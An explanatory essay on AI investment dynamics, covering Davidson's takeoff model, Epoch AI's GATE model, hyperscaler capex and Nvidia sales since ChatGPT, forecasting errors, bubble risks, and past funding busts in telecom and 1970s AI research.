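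### What investors missed in the 2010s

Carl Shulman gave a reason to think investors had been holding back. In another exchange with Yudkowsky, he remarked that developers had not pushed scaling to its financial limit over the past decade. They could have trained much larger models years earlier with money the big technology companies already had.

When Google announced its language model PaLM in 2022, nobody had come close to spending all they could on a single model. PaLM was the largest publicly known training run at the time, and its computing cost around $10 million. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, was spending about $1 billion a year, and even there, salaries had until recently cost more than the computing power for experiments.

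But investors may have had good reasons to wait, such as the two Jaime Sevilla suggested: cheaper computing next year and the risk of a failed run. Cheaper computing explains little at this scale. If waiting a year makes a $10 million model four times cheaper, the developer saves $7.5 million. No one who expected AI to earn even a billion dollars a year would give up a year's lead for that. The risk of failure is a better reason, because in 2015 it was far from obvious that larger language models would become useful at all. An investor could reasonably have bet against them, but that still means the market did not anticipate what happened.

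The timing of past accelerations also suggests that investors react to capability. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images, won a major competition by a wide margin. Christiano himself describes it as a prototype that brought a giant, fast change in people's views. According to OpenAI's figures, growth in compute sped up that same year. The second acceleration was the 2023 surge in AI chip sales. Both followed a striking public demonstration, and both times growth later slowed.

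Two cases can't prove much, and other things changed in those years too. In 2012, for instance, researchers had only recently learned to train neural networks well on graphics chips. But if investors had seen these results coming, growth should have sped up beforehand. Christiano's picture fits the periods between the demonstrations well, when many companies raised their spending at a fairly steady rate, but the demonstrations themselves seem to have changed that rate.

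### Davidson's wake-up

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses a simulation in which investors react to AI's capabilities. Davidson believed that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy even before it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks humans can. Yet annual investment in AI was only in the tens of billions. Governments, chipmakers and investors knew that AI was important, but he thought their actions showed that they greatly underestimated it. He calls the moment they realize this the "wake-up".

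The simulation works as a loop:

1. Developers spend money on chips and research, and this raises the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Each cognitive task has a threshold, the effective compute at which AI becomes able to do it. When the largest run passes that threshold, and there are enough chips to run the new model widely, AI takes over the task. The people who used to do it move to tasks that AI can't do yet.
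3. When AI can do 6 percent of cognitive tasks, the important actors wake up. From then on they increase spending about as fast as the supply of chips and researchers allows.
4. The extra money pushes the largest run past more thresholds. AI also takes over some of the research, so progress speeds up further.
5. This continues until AI can do every task.

With Davidson's best guesses for all the settings, AI can do 20 percent of cognitive work in about 2036 and all of it by 2040. The percentage weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

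Davidson uses a rough method to value automation. If AI takes over 6 percent of tasks, the same number of people can concentrate on the other 94 percent, and output rises by about 6 percent. With his figure of $85 trillion for the world economy, that is a little over $5 trillion a year. He thinks the wake-up will probably come well before AI produces that much, when impressive demonstrations make its potential obvious.

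Spending in the model therefore grows faster after the wake-up, but it doesn't jump. Davidson expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, or 2.1-fold a year. After the wake-up, he assumes that spending on the largest run, measured in effect by the number of chips, grows 2.6-fold a year until a single run uses about as large a share of the world's chips as it can. Growth then falls to 1.25-fold a year. Each year of the fast phase puts spending only about three and a half months further ahead of the earlier 2.1-fold trend. The increase in growth is larger if growth has already slowed, as Davidson assumes it will after 2030 if the wake-up hasn't happened by then.

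The fast phase seems to have started early. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which is already faster than the rate Davidson assumes after the wake-up. Yet in 2023 Davidson judged that AI probably couldn't readily do even 1 percent of cognitive tasks, and his model triggers the wake-up at 6 percent. Investors had evidently begun to respond to demonstrations, and to the prospect of automation, long before AI reached that level. This supports his general account of the wake-up but not the trigger in his model.

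The main criticism of the model is about how it spreads tasks by difficulty. Users choose the effective compute needed for full automation and the gap between that and the compute needed for 20 percent automation. The code calculates every other threshold from these two numbers, including those below 20 percent. If a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thinks, but leaves the 20 percent requirement unchanged, the code stretches the entire range. Easy tasks then need less compute, even though the user has learned nothing new about them.

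The thresholds below follow from the model's formula. They are in FLOP, assuming algorithms as efficient as those of 2020.

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Davidson's best guess | Full automation 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4×10³⁰ | 3×10²⁹ |
| 6 percent (wake-up) | 5×10³⁰ | 5×10²⁹ |
| 20 percent | 10³² | 10³² |
| 50 percent | 5×10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 100 percent | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |

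The wake-up now requires only a tenth as much effective compute and comes about two and a half years earlier, so making full automation harder brings the investment boom forward. Just as strangely, if an algorithm makes everything above the 20 percent mark easy, the wake-up happens about three years later. Both effects disappear if the code instead sets the lower thresholds as fixed fractions of the 20 percent threshold.

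Davidson's partial defense is that if tasks above the 20 percent mark are close together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too. That's a plausible rule of thumb but a weak basis for moving an investment boom by two or three years, especially since real investors would be reacting to what AI can do at the time and would know very little about the hardest tasks.

A broader objection is that Davidson's model may leave out some real-world relationships. AI might quickly master a set of easy tasks and then stall because there isn't enough good data for the harder ones. Disappointed investors could then withdraw, and AGI would arrive much later even if the computing power it needed was modest. In the model, money funds automation and automation brings in more money, but there is no stage at which investors decide they were wrong.

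### What a planner with perfect foresight would spend

Another way to test whether investors anticipate AI is to work out what they would spend if they did. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, describes an economic model that Epoch AI built for this purpose. In the model, an imaginary planner runs the world economy and knows in advance how much effective compute it takes to automate each share of human work. Every year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner aims to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting somewhat less.

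The planner cannot buy everything at once, because expanding quickly is expensive. For ordinary capital, the cost of adding an amount I to an existing stock K is

cost = I + a × I² / (2K)

where a is roughly the number of years in which the stock could double without serious strain. Suppose a is one year. Adding 10 percent to the stock in a year then costs 5 percent more than the normal price. Doubling the stock costs 50 percent more, and adding ten times the existing stock costs six times the normal price. *GATE* treats computing power in a similar way, since chip factories and their suppliers also struggle to expand quickly.

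Even with these costs, the planner invests heavily. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. The backers of Stargate, the data center project that OpenAI announced that year, committed $500 billion, one-fiftieth as much, and planned to spend it over several years. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in computing power alone may exceed 10 percent of world output, about fifty times the level at the time.

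If these numbers are even roughly right, investors in 2025 had anticipated very little, and spending could rise as much as fiftyfold if everyone came to believe what the planner knows. If spending tripled every year, as in Epoch AI's projections for the largest training run, a fiftyfold increase would take 3.6 years. A sudden change in beliefs could therefore put spending at most that far ahead of the trend. Computing power would gain less, because the price of chips would rise steeply.

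However, some of the fiftyfold gap is money that even perfectly informed companies would not spend, so no demonstration of AI's capabilities would lead them to spend it. The planner in *GATE* counts benefits to everyone, while a company counts only what it can earn. Much of the value of a new algorithm goes to competitors who copy it and to customers who pay less. *GATE* has an optional setting that makes the planner undervalue research for this reason, and turning it on lowers investment.

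The forecasts are also extreme enough to raise doubts about the model. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were astonished that its standard settings predict that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027. That growth depends on investment that nobody made in 2025, so if it fails to appear, this will mainly confirm that real investors don't behave like the model's planner, and won't show whether the model is right about the technology.

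A second optional setting is more useful for judging how investors might change their minds. It replaces the planner's foresight with several theories of how far automation can go. The theories make the same predictions about the early stages, but only one allows full automation. In the others, AI stalls at some point, however much compute it uses. When AI passes the point where a theory predicts a stall, the planner drops that theory and spreads its probability over those that remain.

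Suppose investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will stall at automating 20 percent of tasks, a 30 percent chance that it will stall at half of them, and a 20 percent chance that it will automate them all. Progress from 15 to 20 percent of tasks is consistent with all three outcomes, so their beliefs stay the same. When AI reaches 21 percent, they can rule out the first outcome, and the probability of full automation jumps from 20 to 40 percent. Rational investors would then want to spend a lot more, although AI has become only slightly better.

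This gives a plausible economic explanation for Yudkowsky's boardroom example, but the size of the jump depends on how varied investors' doubts are. If investors held a hundred different theories about where AI will stall, each small advance would rule out one of them and confidence would rise gradually, much as Christiano expects. Confidence jumps when many investors share the same doubt, for example that AI will never be reliable enough to work unsupervised, and a single result removes it.

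Epoch AI's *GATE* also leaves out rivalry between companies, so it can't show a company spending heavily because it fears that another will get there first. In the simulation, the theory that allows full automation is always true, whatever probabilities a user chooses, so each discovery makes AI look more promising to the planner. Uncertainty can delay the planner's investment, but the simulation can't produce a crash caused by AI progress stalling.

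## Capital spending since ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 is the best test so far of whether people spend more on AI once they have seen what it can do. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and there are now almost four years of company accounts to compare with the years before.

Much of the money came from five companies: Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which spent considerably less than the others. The industry calls them hyperscalers because their data centers are so large. By Epoch AI's count, they owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so their capital expenditure (capex) is a fair guide to total investment in AI computing.

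The table below draws on Charles Fitzgerald's yearly tallies on Platformonomics, a blog about cloud computing, from *Follow the CAPEX* (2022) to *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The last row gives the companies' plans as of October, from *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The two columns on the right count only Amazon's cloud business, AWS, not its warehouses and delivery network. Their 2026 figures are based on the assumption that AWS takes 70 percent of Amazon's total, close to its share in 2025.

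| Year | Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Change | Without Amazon's retail business | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $143 billion | | $92 billion | |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +11% | $120 billion | +30% |
| 2023 | $155 billion | −3% | $126 billion | +6% |
| 2024 | $251 billion | +62% | $221 billion | +75% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +66% | $378 billion | +71% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | +73% to +78% | about $660 billion | about +75% |

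Oracle spends much less than the others. In December 2025 it raised its planned capex for the year to $50 billion, according to CIO Dive. Press reports often give a higher total for 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026), for example, gives $828 billion, which leaves out Oracle but includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

### What capex includes, and how much of it is for AI

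Capex is spending on things that last for years, such as land, buildings, servers and chips. Companies define it differently when they talk to investors. Microsoft counts equipment it has received but not yet paid for, while Alphabet and Oracle count only cash payments. Epoch AI therefore builds its own measure from the cash payments for property and equipment and the value of new finance leases in the companies' regulatory filings. Finance leases are long leases that amount to buying on credit. On this measure, the five companies' capex grew 72 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 66 to 78 percent.

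Capital spending leaves out computing power that the companies rent from others, because accountants treat that as a running cost. Microsoft was already paying smaller cloud companies billions of dollars to rent AI chips in 2023.

None of the five discloses how much of its capex is for AI. The research firm CreditSights, cited by Silicon Canals, estimated the share at roughly 75 percent for 2026, which would be about $550 billion for the four largest spenders. The share was far lower in 2023. Microsoft had spent 13 or 14 percent of its revenue on capex for years, and in 2023 that figure rose by about four points. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024) treats the increase as a rough measure of new AI spending, which gives $9 billion, or 22 percent of Microsoft's capex that year.

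If the other three companies had spent the same share of their capex on AI in 2023, the four would have spent about $34 billion on it. AI capex would then have grown sixteenfold in three years, or 2.5-fold a year, while total capex grew 1.7-fold a year. The estimates for both the first and last years are rough. The other companies were behind Microsoft in 2023, which makes $34 billion too high, but the estimate also leaves out any AI chips that Microsoft bought out of its normal budget. Still, AI capex has clearly grown much faster than the total.

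### Whether capex broke its trend

How sharp the break looks depends on the baseline period. The data-chart site Voronoi puts the same four companies' capex at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, growth of 32 percent a year. Growth at that rate from 2021 would have brought their spending to $430 billion in 2025, slightly more than they actually spent. By this measure, they were behind their old trend until this year, and their plans for 2026 put them only eleven months ahead of it.

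That figure is probably too low, because in 2021, the starting year, Amazon was doubling its warehouse network to cope with the pandemic. Excluding Amazon's retail business, the plans for 2026 are 1.8 times what the old trend predicts, or 2.2 years ahead of it. Starting from 2023 gives 2.6 years for total capex, but this exaggerates the surge because spending was unusually low that year. The same low starting point inflates Epoch AI's 72 percent. From 2022 to 2025, the four companies' capex grew only 38 percent a year.

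Capex fell slightly in 2023, and then its growth rate roughly doubled and stayed there. At 72 percent a year, capex grows about as much in one year as it would have in two at the old rate, so its lead over the old trend widens by about a year every year. There is no sign yet of a slowdown. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

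### Nvidia's sales did jump

Nvidia sells most AI chips, and its data-center revenue follows AI spending more closely than its customers' capex does. The figures below for early 2023 come from Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA's Data Center 'Tipping Point' Tempts A.I. Brink with Cloud Giants*, and the rest come from Nvidia's own results: Nvidia (2024), Nvidia (2025) and Nvidia (November 2026). The October 2025 figure is calculated from the growth reported a year later.

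| Quarter ending in | Data-center revenue | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $3.6 billion | |
| January 2024 | $18.4 billion | 5.1× |
| January 2025 | $35.6 billion | 1.9× |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 1.6× |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 2.1× |

Nothing in the preceding months pointed to this. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* puts data-center revenue growth for the year to January 2024 at 217 percent, and GovConWire puts that year's revenue at $47.5 billion. Revenue the year before was therefore about $15 billion, or $3.75 billion a quarter, so the $3.6 billion for the quarter ending in January 2023 was slightly below average.

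According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, and growth then settled at about 70 percent a year. If sales had also grown 70 percent in 2023, they would have been a third of their actual level in January 2024. The 2023 jump put Nvidia about two years ahead of a steady 70 percent trend. By October 2026 the lead had widened to 2.7 years, because growth had picked up again since Epoch AI wrote its summary in May.

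Much of the recent acceleration comes from buyers outside the big five. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), hyperscale customers provided $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the latest quarter. The other $47.5 billion came from AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses, and had nearly tripled in a year. That leaves growth of about 71 percent for revenue from hyperscale customers, almost exactly the trend in capex.

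Nvidia's data-center revenue rose by more than $32 billion in 2023, while the capex of the four companies, its biggest customers, fell by about $4 billion. Large cloud providers made up more than half of that revenue by the end of the year, so they must have paid for many of the chips by buying less of something else. Amazon's finance chief told analysts that the company would spend less on warehouses and transport and put some of the difference into computing infrastructure, including for generative AI (S&P Global, 2023).

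AI capex jumped because companies shifted spending from other uses, before their total capex began to grow faster. They have little room left to do this. If AI already takes 75 percent of capex, shifting the rest would raise AI spending by a third. At 2.5-fold growth a year, AI spending rises by that much in less than four months.

### Why the largest training runs stayed on trend

The computation used in the largest training runs has neither jumped nor started growing faster. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much as GPT-4, released 28 months earlier. That is about fourfold growth a year, at the low end of the usual four to five times.

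One reason is that the largest training run was too small a share of the hyperscalers' budgets for their total to affect it. PaLM, then the largest run, used $10 million of computing, less than a ten-thousandth of what Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent on capex in 2022. If that cost has grown 3.5-fold a year since then, the largest run would now cost about $1.5 billion, or 0.2 percent of the four companies' capex. Buying the chips for such a run costs several times more, but they can be reused. Developers could therefore keep enlarging their biggest runs in 2022 and 2023 while total capex stayed flat. When capex then rose sharply, most of the new chips went to other work, such as running models for customers.

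The surge may still have been necessary to keep the trend going. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If spending also grows 70 percent a year, companies can buy 2.2 times as much computing power each year. If spending grew at the old rate of 32 percent, they could buy 1.7 times as much. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, in line with the growth of training runs, so the company was already taking a growing share of the world's chips. Had capital spending stayed on its old path, OpenAI and its rivals would have had to bid chips away from other users much sooner.

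From 2023 to 2026, training compute kept growing steadily while spending on AI hardware rose far faster than before. Steady growth in training compute is therefore weak evidence that the inputs behind it also grew steadily.

### Forecasters kept expecting a slowdown

Nvidia itself did not foresee the jump. In February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release, it expected revenue of $6.5 billion for the next quarter, 7 percent more than in the quarter just ended. Within a year, its quarterly revenue had reached $22.1 billion.

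The companies also underestimated their own spending. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) lists their forecasts for 2025 as $105 billion at Amazon, $75 billion at Google and $60–65 billion at Meta. Together, the three spent 23 percent more than that. Microsoft's figure is harder to compare because it gives guidance for years ending in June, but it had told investors to expect slower growth in the following year and later reversed that guidance. The same pattern appeared in 2026, when the four companies' combined plans rose from a little over $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion by July.

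Professional analysts' forecasts were worse. In a January note quoted by Fortune (2026), Ohsung Kwon and colleagues at Wells Fargo pointed out that AI capital spending over the past year had beaten the consensus forecast by 50 percentage points. The consensus for 2026 was again for growth to slow sharply, to 34 percent, but the companies' current plans imply more than twice that.

Extending the trend would have given a much better forecast. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* did so early in 2026 and projected $770 billion for the five companies, while noting that company statements and analysts pointed to a lower figure. The companies' latest plans add up to $770–790 billion if Oracle spends about $50 billion.

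Some of these errors may be deliberate caution, since a finance chief would rather raise a spending plan than explain why the company missed it. That doesn't explain the analysts' errors, because they had every reason to correct for such caution. They seem to have assumed that growth of 70 percent could not last, a sensible assumption for almost any large industry, but they were wrong about when it would end. Several banks now expect AI capex to reach $1 trillion in 2027. For the four largest spenders, that would mean growth of about 37 percent, so the forecast again assumes that growth will halve.

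Forecasts have also been too high. Early in 2022 Fitzgerald thought Google's capex might approach $50 billion that year, because the company had replaced its servers on a four-year cycle since 2006 and the next round was due. Google spent $31.5 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023). Extrapolation did well from 2024 to 2026 because growth happened to be steady, but a forecast that extended the trend from 2021 would have been badly wrong by 2023.

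### What set off the surge

The best evidence that ChatGPT set off the rise in capital spending is that Microsoft's spending sped up a year before the other companies'. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and ran ChatGPT in its data centers. Its capex had been rising steadily, and in 2023 it grew 45 percent. That year Google's capex rose 2 percent, while Meta's and AWS's fell. All three sped up their spending in 2024. A general recovery in technology spending or an improvement in chips would not explain why Microsoft moved first.

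Google's delay was partly due to the time even an experienced builder needs to put up data centers. Its spending began to climb late in 2023. In remarks quoted by S&P Global, Ruth Porat, its finance chief at the time, attributed the increase to the company's outlook for AI.

These delays also help explain why total capex accelerated instead of jumping. Microsoft's capex grew fastest in 2024, by 83 percent. Google's and Meta's grew faster in 2025 than in 2024. Late in 2024 Microsoft slowed its building and gave up large data-center leases, but this barely showed in the total because the others were speeding up their spending. If all four had reacted to ChatGPT as quickly as Microsoft did, the same increase would have looked much more like a jump.

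It is less clear exactly what ChatGPT demonstrated. It showed that a language model could hold a useful conversation and that enormous numbers of people wanted to use one. Microsoft ran short of capacity soon after the launch, so some of its early spending went on serving existing users. A more capable model that nobody had heard of might not have had the same effect on spending, which is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's example of the company board.

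In 2023, Nvidia's customers spent more than forty times as much on its data-center products as general-purpose AI systems earned, so revenue at the time can't explain the start of the surge. These customers were reacting to AI capabilities they had just seen, but spending that much only made sense as a bet on much larger revenue later.

Since then, revenue has explained the spending much better. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48 percent. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for the text that models process and produce was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs.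 revenue* finds that the five companies' capex has grown more than twice as fast as their total revenue since 2021. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (March 2026) judged that analysts could not yet connect the spending to appreciable returns.

The revenue explanation fits Meta least well. Meta spent 44 percent of its revenue on capex in 2025, the highest share of the four companies, even though it was the only one without a large cloud business through which to rent out its chips. Rivalry fits Meta's spending better. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. If every company thinks this way, each one's spending gives the others a reason to spend more, whatever their customers are paying at the time.

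However, rivalry cannot explain why spending rose when it did, because the same companies were already competing with each other in 2021, when Google's capex was at its lowest share of revenue in nine years. ChatGPT gave them a reason to think AI was worth competing over. Rivalry then probably increased the spending and spread it to companies that had no immediate use for the chips.

Cheap finance is the weakest of the usual explanations for the surge in capex. Capex stalled in 2022 and 2023 as interest rates rose, and it took off when borrowing was still much more expensive than in 2021. But the companies had cash. S&P Global (2026) calculates that in 2021 the companies in the S&P 500 index held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capex, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. This cash allowed them to increase spending so sharply without first having to persuade lenders,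 though it doesn't explain why they began. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more on capex than their operations brought in, so a second surge of the same proportions would need much more outside money.

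## Sudden falls in spending

Companies that need outside money for capital spending depend on lenders and shareholders, who may decide to stop funding them. This never happens in Davidson's model, but investors have abandoned a technology before, even while its use was still growing.

### How a boom turns

S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) divides investment booms into four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. Companies first invest because they expect good returns on new equipment, and they often keep investing even when credit tightens. The boom turns when the next investment earns no more than it costs to finance, and several years of low investment may follow.

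Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6 percent interest for a data center that lasts five years. Customers pay $3.5 billion a year to use it, power and staff cost $0.5 billion, and the equipment loses $2 billion of its value each year. That leaves $1 billion, a return of 10 percent. If competition then pushes prices down by 15 percent, an identical new data center would return less than 5 percent. This doesn't cover the interest, so the company cancels its next order. But it keeps the existing data center running, because customers' payments would still cover power and staff unless prices fell by 86 percent.

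Credit and long construction times make the downturn sharper. In *Fundamental instability*, an essay on the telecommunications industry, Noam (2006) explains that lenders extend more credit when a company's assets are worth more. Rising share prices therefore bring in more money, which pushes them higher, and falling share prices have the reverse effect. New capacity also takes a long time to build, so capacity ordered at the height of the boom arrives when prices are already falling and pushes them down further.

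### Telecom after 2000

American telecom grew more smoothly than almost any other industry. Its revenue rose by an average of 8.4 percent a year from 1920 to the end of the century, and fell in only three years, all during the Great Depression. A forecaster in 1999 had a far longer trend to rely on than anyone has for AI.

New technology and deregulation then set off an investment boom in 1997 that turned to bust in 2000, according to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003). Long-distance carriers had raised their capital spending by 29 percent a year from 1996 to 2001. In the bust, the industry's capital investment halved. Telecom companies worldwide had built up more than $1 trillion of debt, and their shares lost $4 trillion in value. The Economic Policy Institute found that employment among their suppliers, the telephone equipment manufacturers, fell 56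 percent from December 2000. Noam dates the industry's stabilization to 2004, about four years after the bust began, but investment did not return to its bubble-era pace.

Long-distance calls, data traffic and mobile use all kept growing at double-digit rates. But carriers had built so much capacity that some left more than 90 percent of their optical fiber unused, and the price of a circuit fell by 50 to 70 percent a year from 1998 to 2003. With prices falling that fast, use had to at least double every year to keep revenue level.

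### The AI funding cuts of the 1970s

AI research has also had cuts, and they lasted longer. In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its researchers' promises. All but a few British universities then lost their public funding for AI. Large-scale funding returned only in 1983, when the government, alarmed by Japan's computing plans, started the Alvey Programme. The programme put about £350 million into computing research, including AI, over five years. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA spent about $3 million a year on speech understanding from 1971, ended the program in 1976, and did not make another major effort on speech until about 1984.

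These cuts probably lasted eight to ten years because AI had hardly any paying customers. When a government lost interest, researchers had to wait until it returned. Telecom companies still had customers during their bust, and AI companies would too if spending fell today. The four-year telecom slump is therefore the better guide to how long a fall in AI spending would last.

### How exposed the big spenders are

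Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital spending. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that free cash flow at Google's parent company was negative for a second consecutive quarter. *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Meta's also turned negative. *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Meta's capital spending and revenue. Meta's operating cash flow below is calculated from the other figures.

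| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $42.3 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Capex | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Capex as a share of revenue | 40% | 54% |

Neither company is close to running out of money. Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from changes in items such as unpaid customer bills, tax payments and inventory. These changes absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, whereas a year earlier they had added $3.8 billion. Without that swing, operating cash flow would have covered capex comfortably. Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), enough to cover a deficit of $2.1 billion a quarter for almost ten years.

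Companies will reach the limit much sooner if spending keeps accelerating. If Meta doubled its capex while its operating cash flow stayed the same, it would use up its $82 billion in under seven months. Alphabet expects capex of about $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its operating cash flow over the past year was about $180 billion. Even if that keeps growing at this year's 13 percent, capex will exceed it by roughly $90 billion.

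So far, investors have been willing to fill such gaps. In June Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, and in the third quarter it issued another $28.7 billion of debt. Its long-term debt is almost six times what it was a year ago, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). But Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent after its October results. To raise the same sum at the lower price, it would have to sell about 12 percent more shares. One such fall adds only modestly to the cost, but a long series of them would make selling shares an expensive way to pay for data centers.

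The companies have also promised to spend much more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's count of commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Of the total, $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year ago. The total includes some spending unrelated to data centers, but IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) notes that it excludes existing leases and debt. Oracle, which expects positive free cash flow again by 2028, plans to have suppliers finance some of its equipment and customers pay in advance. This reduces the cash Oracle needs at the start of a project but makes more companies depend on its success.

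Anthropic's commitments are far larger relative to its size. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of expected payments for computing.

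Whether Anthropic can afford this depends almost entirely on growth. If the $895 billion fell due evenly over ten years, the company would owe about $90 billion a year. If growth stopped now, its annualized revenue of $68 billion would not cover those payments, even if it had no other costs. But revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, and one more quarter like that would take it to $100 billion a year.

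Long contracts make it harder for companies to cut spending suddenly. Alphabet cannot simply cancel a signed lease, so it might keep paying for data centers for years after its managers had lost faith in them. But if an AI developer cannot pay, its suppliers bear the loss. According to a reader's comment under IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026*, apparently drawing on the Financial Times, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the cloud order books of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If so, trouble at OpenAI and Anthropic could lead these much larger companies to cut spending.

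### Bubble or justified investment

People who consider the boom a bubble can point to costs that the companies have yet to subtract from their profits. When a company buys a chip, it spreads the price over the chip's useful life and subtracts part of it from profit each year, a charge called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, while its capex was $51.4 billion. Even if capex stayed at that level, depreciation would eventually rise to about the same amount. With today's revenue and other costs, that would turn Alphabet's quarterly operating profit of $40.6 billion into a loss of more than $2 billion.

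S&P Global finds that capex is now higher relative to depreciation than at the peak of the dot-com boom. It thinks the AI boom is still less financially fragile than the dot-com boom was, because companies have paid for so much of it in cash, but it sees the shift toward debt as the main risk.

The opposite view rests on revenue, which is growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Google's cloud revenue doubled and its profit margin widened to 36 percent, whereas a glut of computing power would probably have narrowed it. Critics object that much of this money is circular, because cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on cloud computing. That may be true of some developers, but Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all of its operating expenses in the third quarter, and it made a profit excluding stock-based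 pay and $2 billion of charitable charges.

The price of computing is probably the best evidence against a glut today. Nolan reports that Anthropic pays significantly more for computing under short-term deals than under its long-term contracts, whereas telecom companies in 2001 had capacity that almost no one wanted. The price of AI itself is under some pressure. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion.

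Revenue growth therefore justifies the chips companies have already bought much better than it justifies their commitments for the next decade. The analyst Luke Lango, quoted by Gerut, argues that Alphabet has trouble paying for its expansion, not finding customers. That description is reasonable, but it would also have fitted many telecom companies in 2000.

Spending could fall even while demand for AI is still growing quickly. Suppose companies own 100 units of computing power and expect to need three times as much next year. They buy 200 units and end up with 300. If they then expect demand to grow by only 50 percent, they need 450 units and buy 150, a quarter less than the year before. A bust in AI spending may well start this way, with demand still growing but more slowly than companies had planned for.

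### What happens to the stock of chips

Chips that companies already own keep running after a cut in spending. Suppose the stock of AI chips has been tripling every year, each chip lasts five years, and companies bought 100 units of computing power this year. They bought 33 units last year, 11 the year before, and so on, for a total stock of about 149 units. Next year they cut purchases to 50 units and keep them there.

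| Years after the boom's peak | Bought | Scrapped | Stock | Stock if tripling had continued | Years behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 149 | 149 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 198 | 448 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 50 | 4 | 244 | 1,344 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 11 | 283 | 4,033 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 50 | 33 | 300 | 12,100 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 36,300 | 4.5 |

Although purchases halve immediately, the stock grows by a third in the first year and doubles within four. It shrinks only in the fifth year, when companies scrap the chips they bought at the peak, and then levels off at 250 units. Even if companies stopped buying altogether, the stock would still be 89 percent of its original size after three years, because few of the chips would be old. It would then fall to zero after five.

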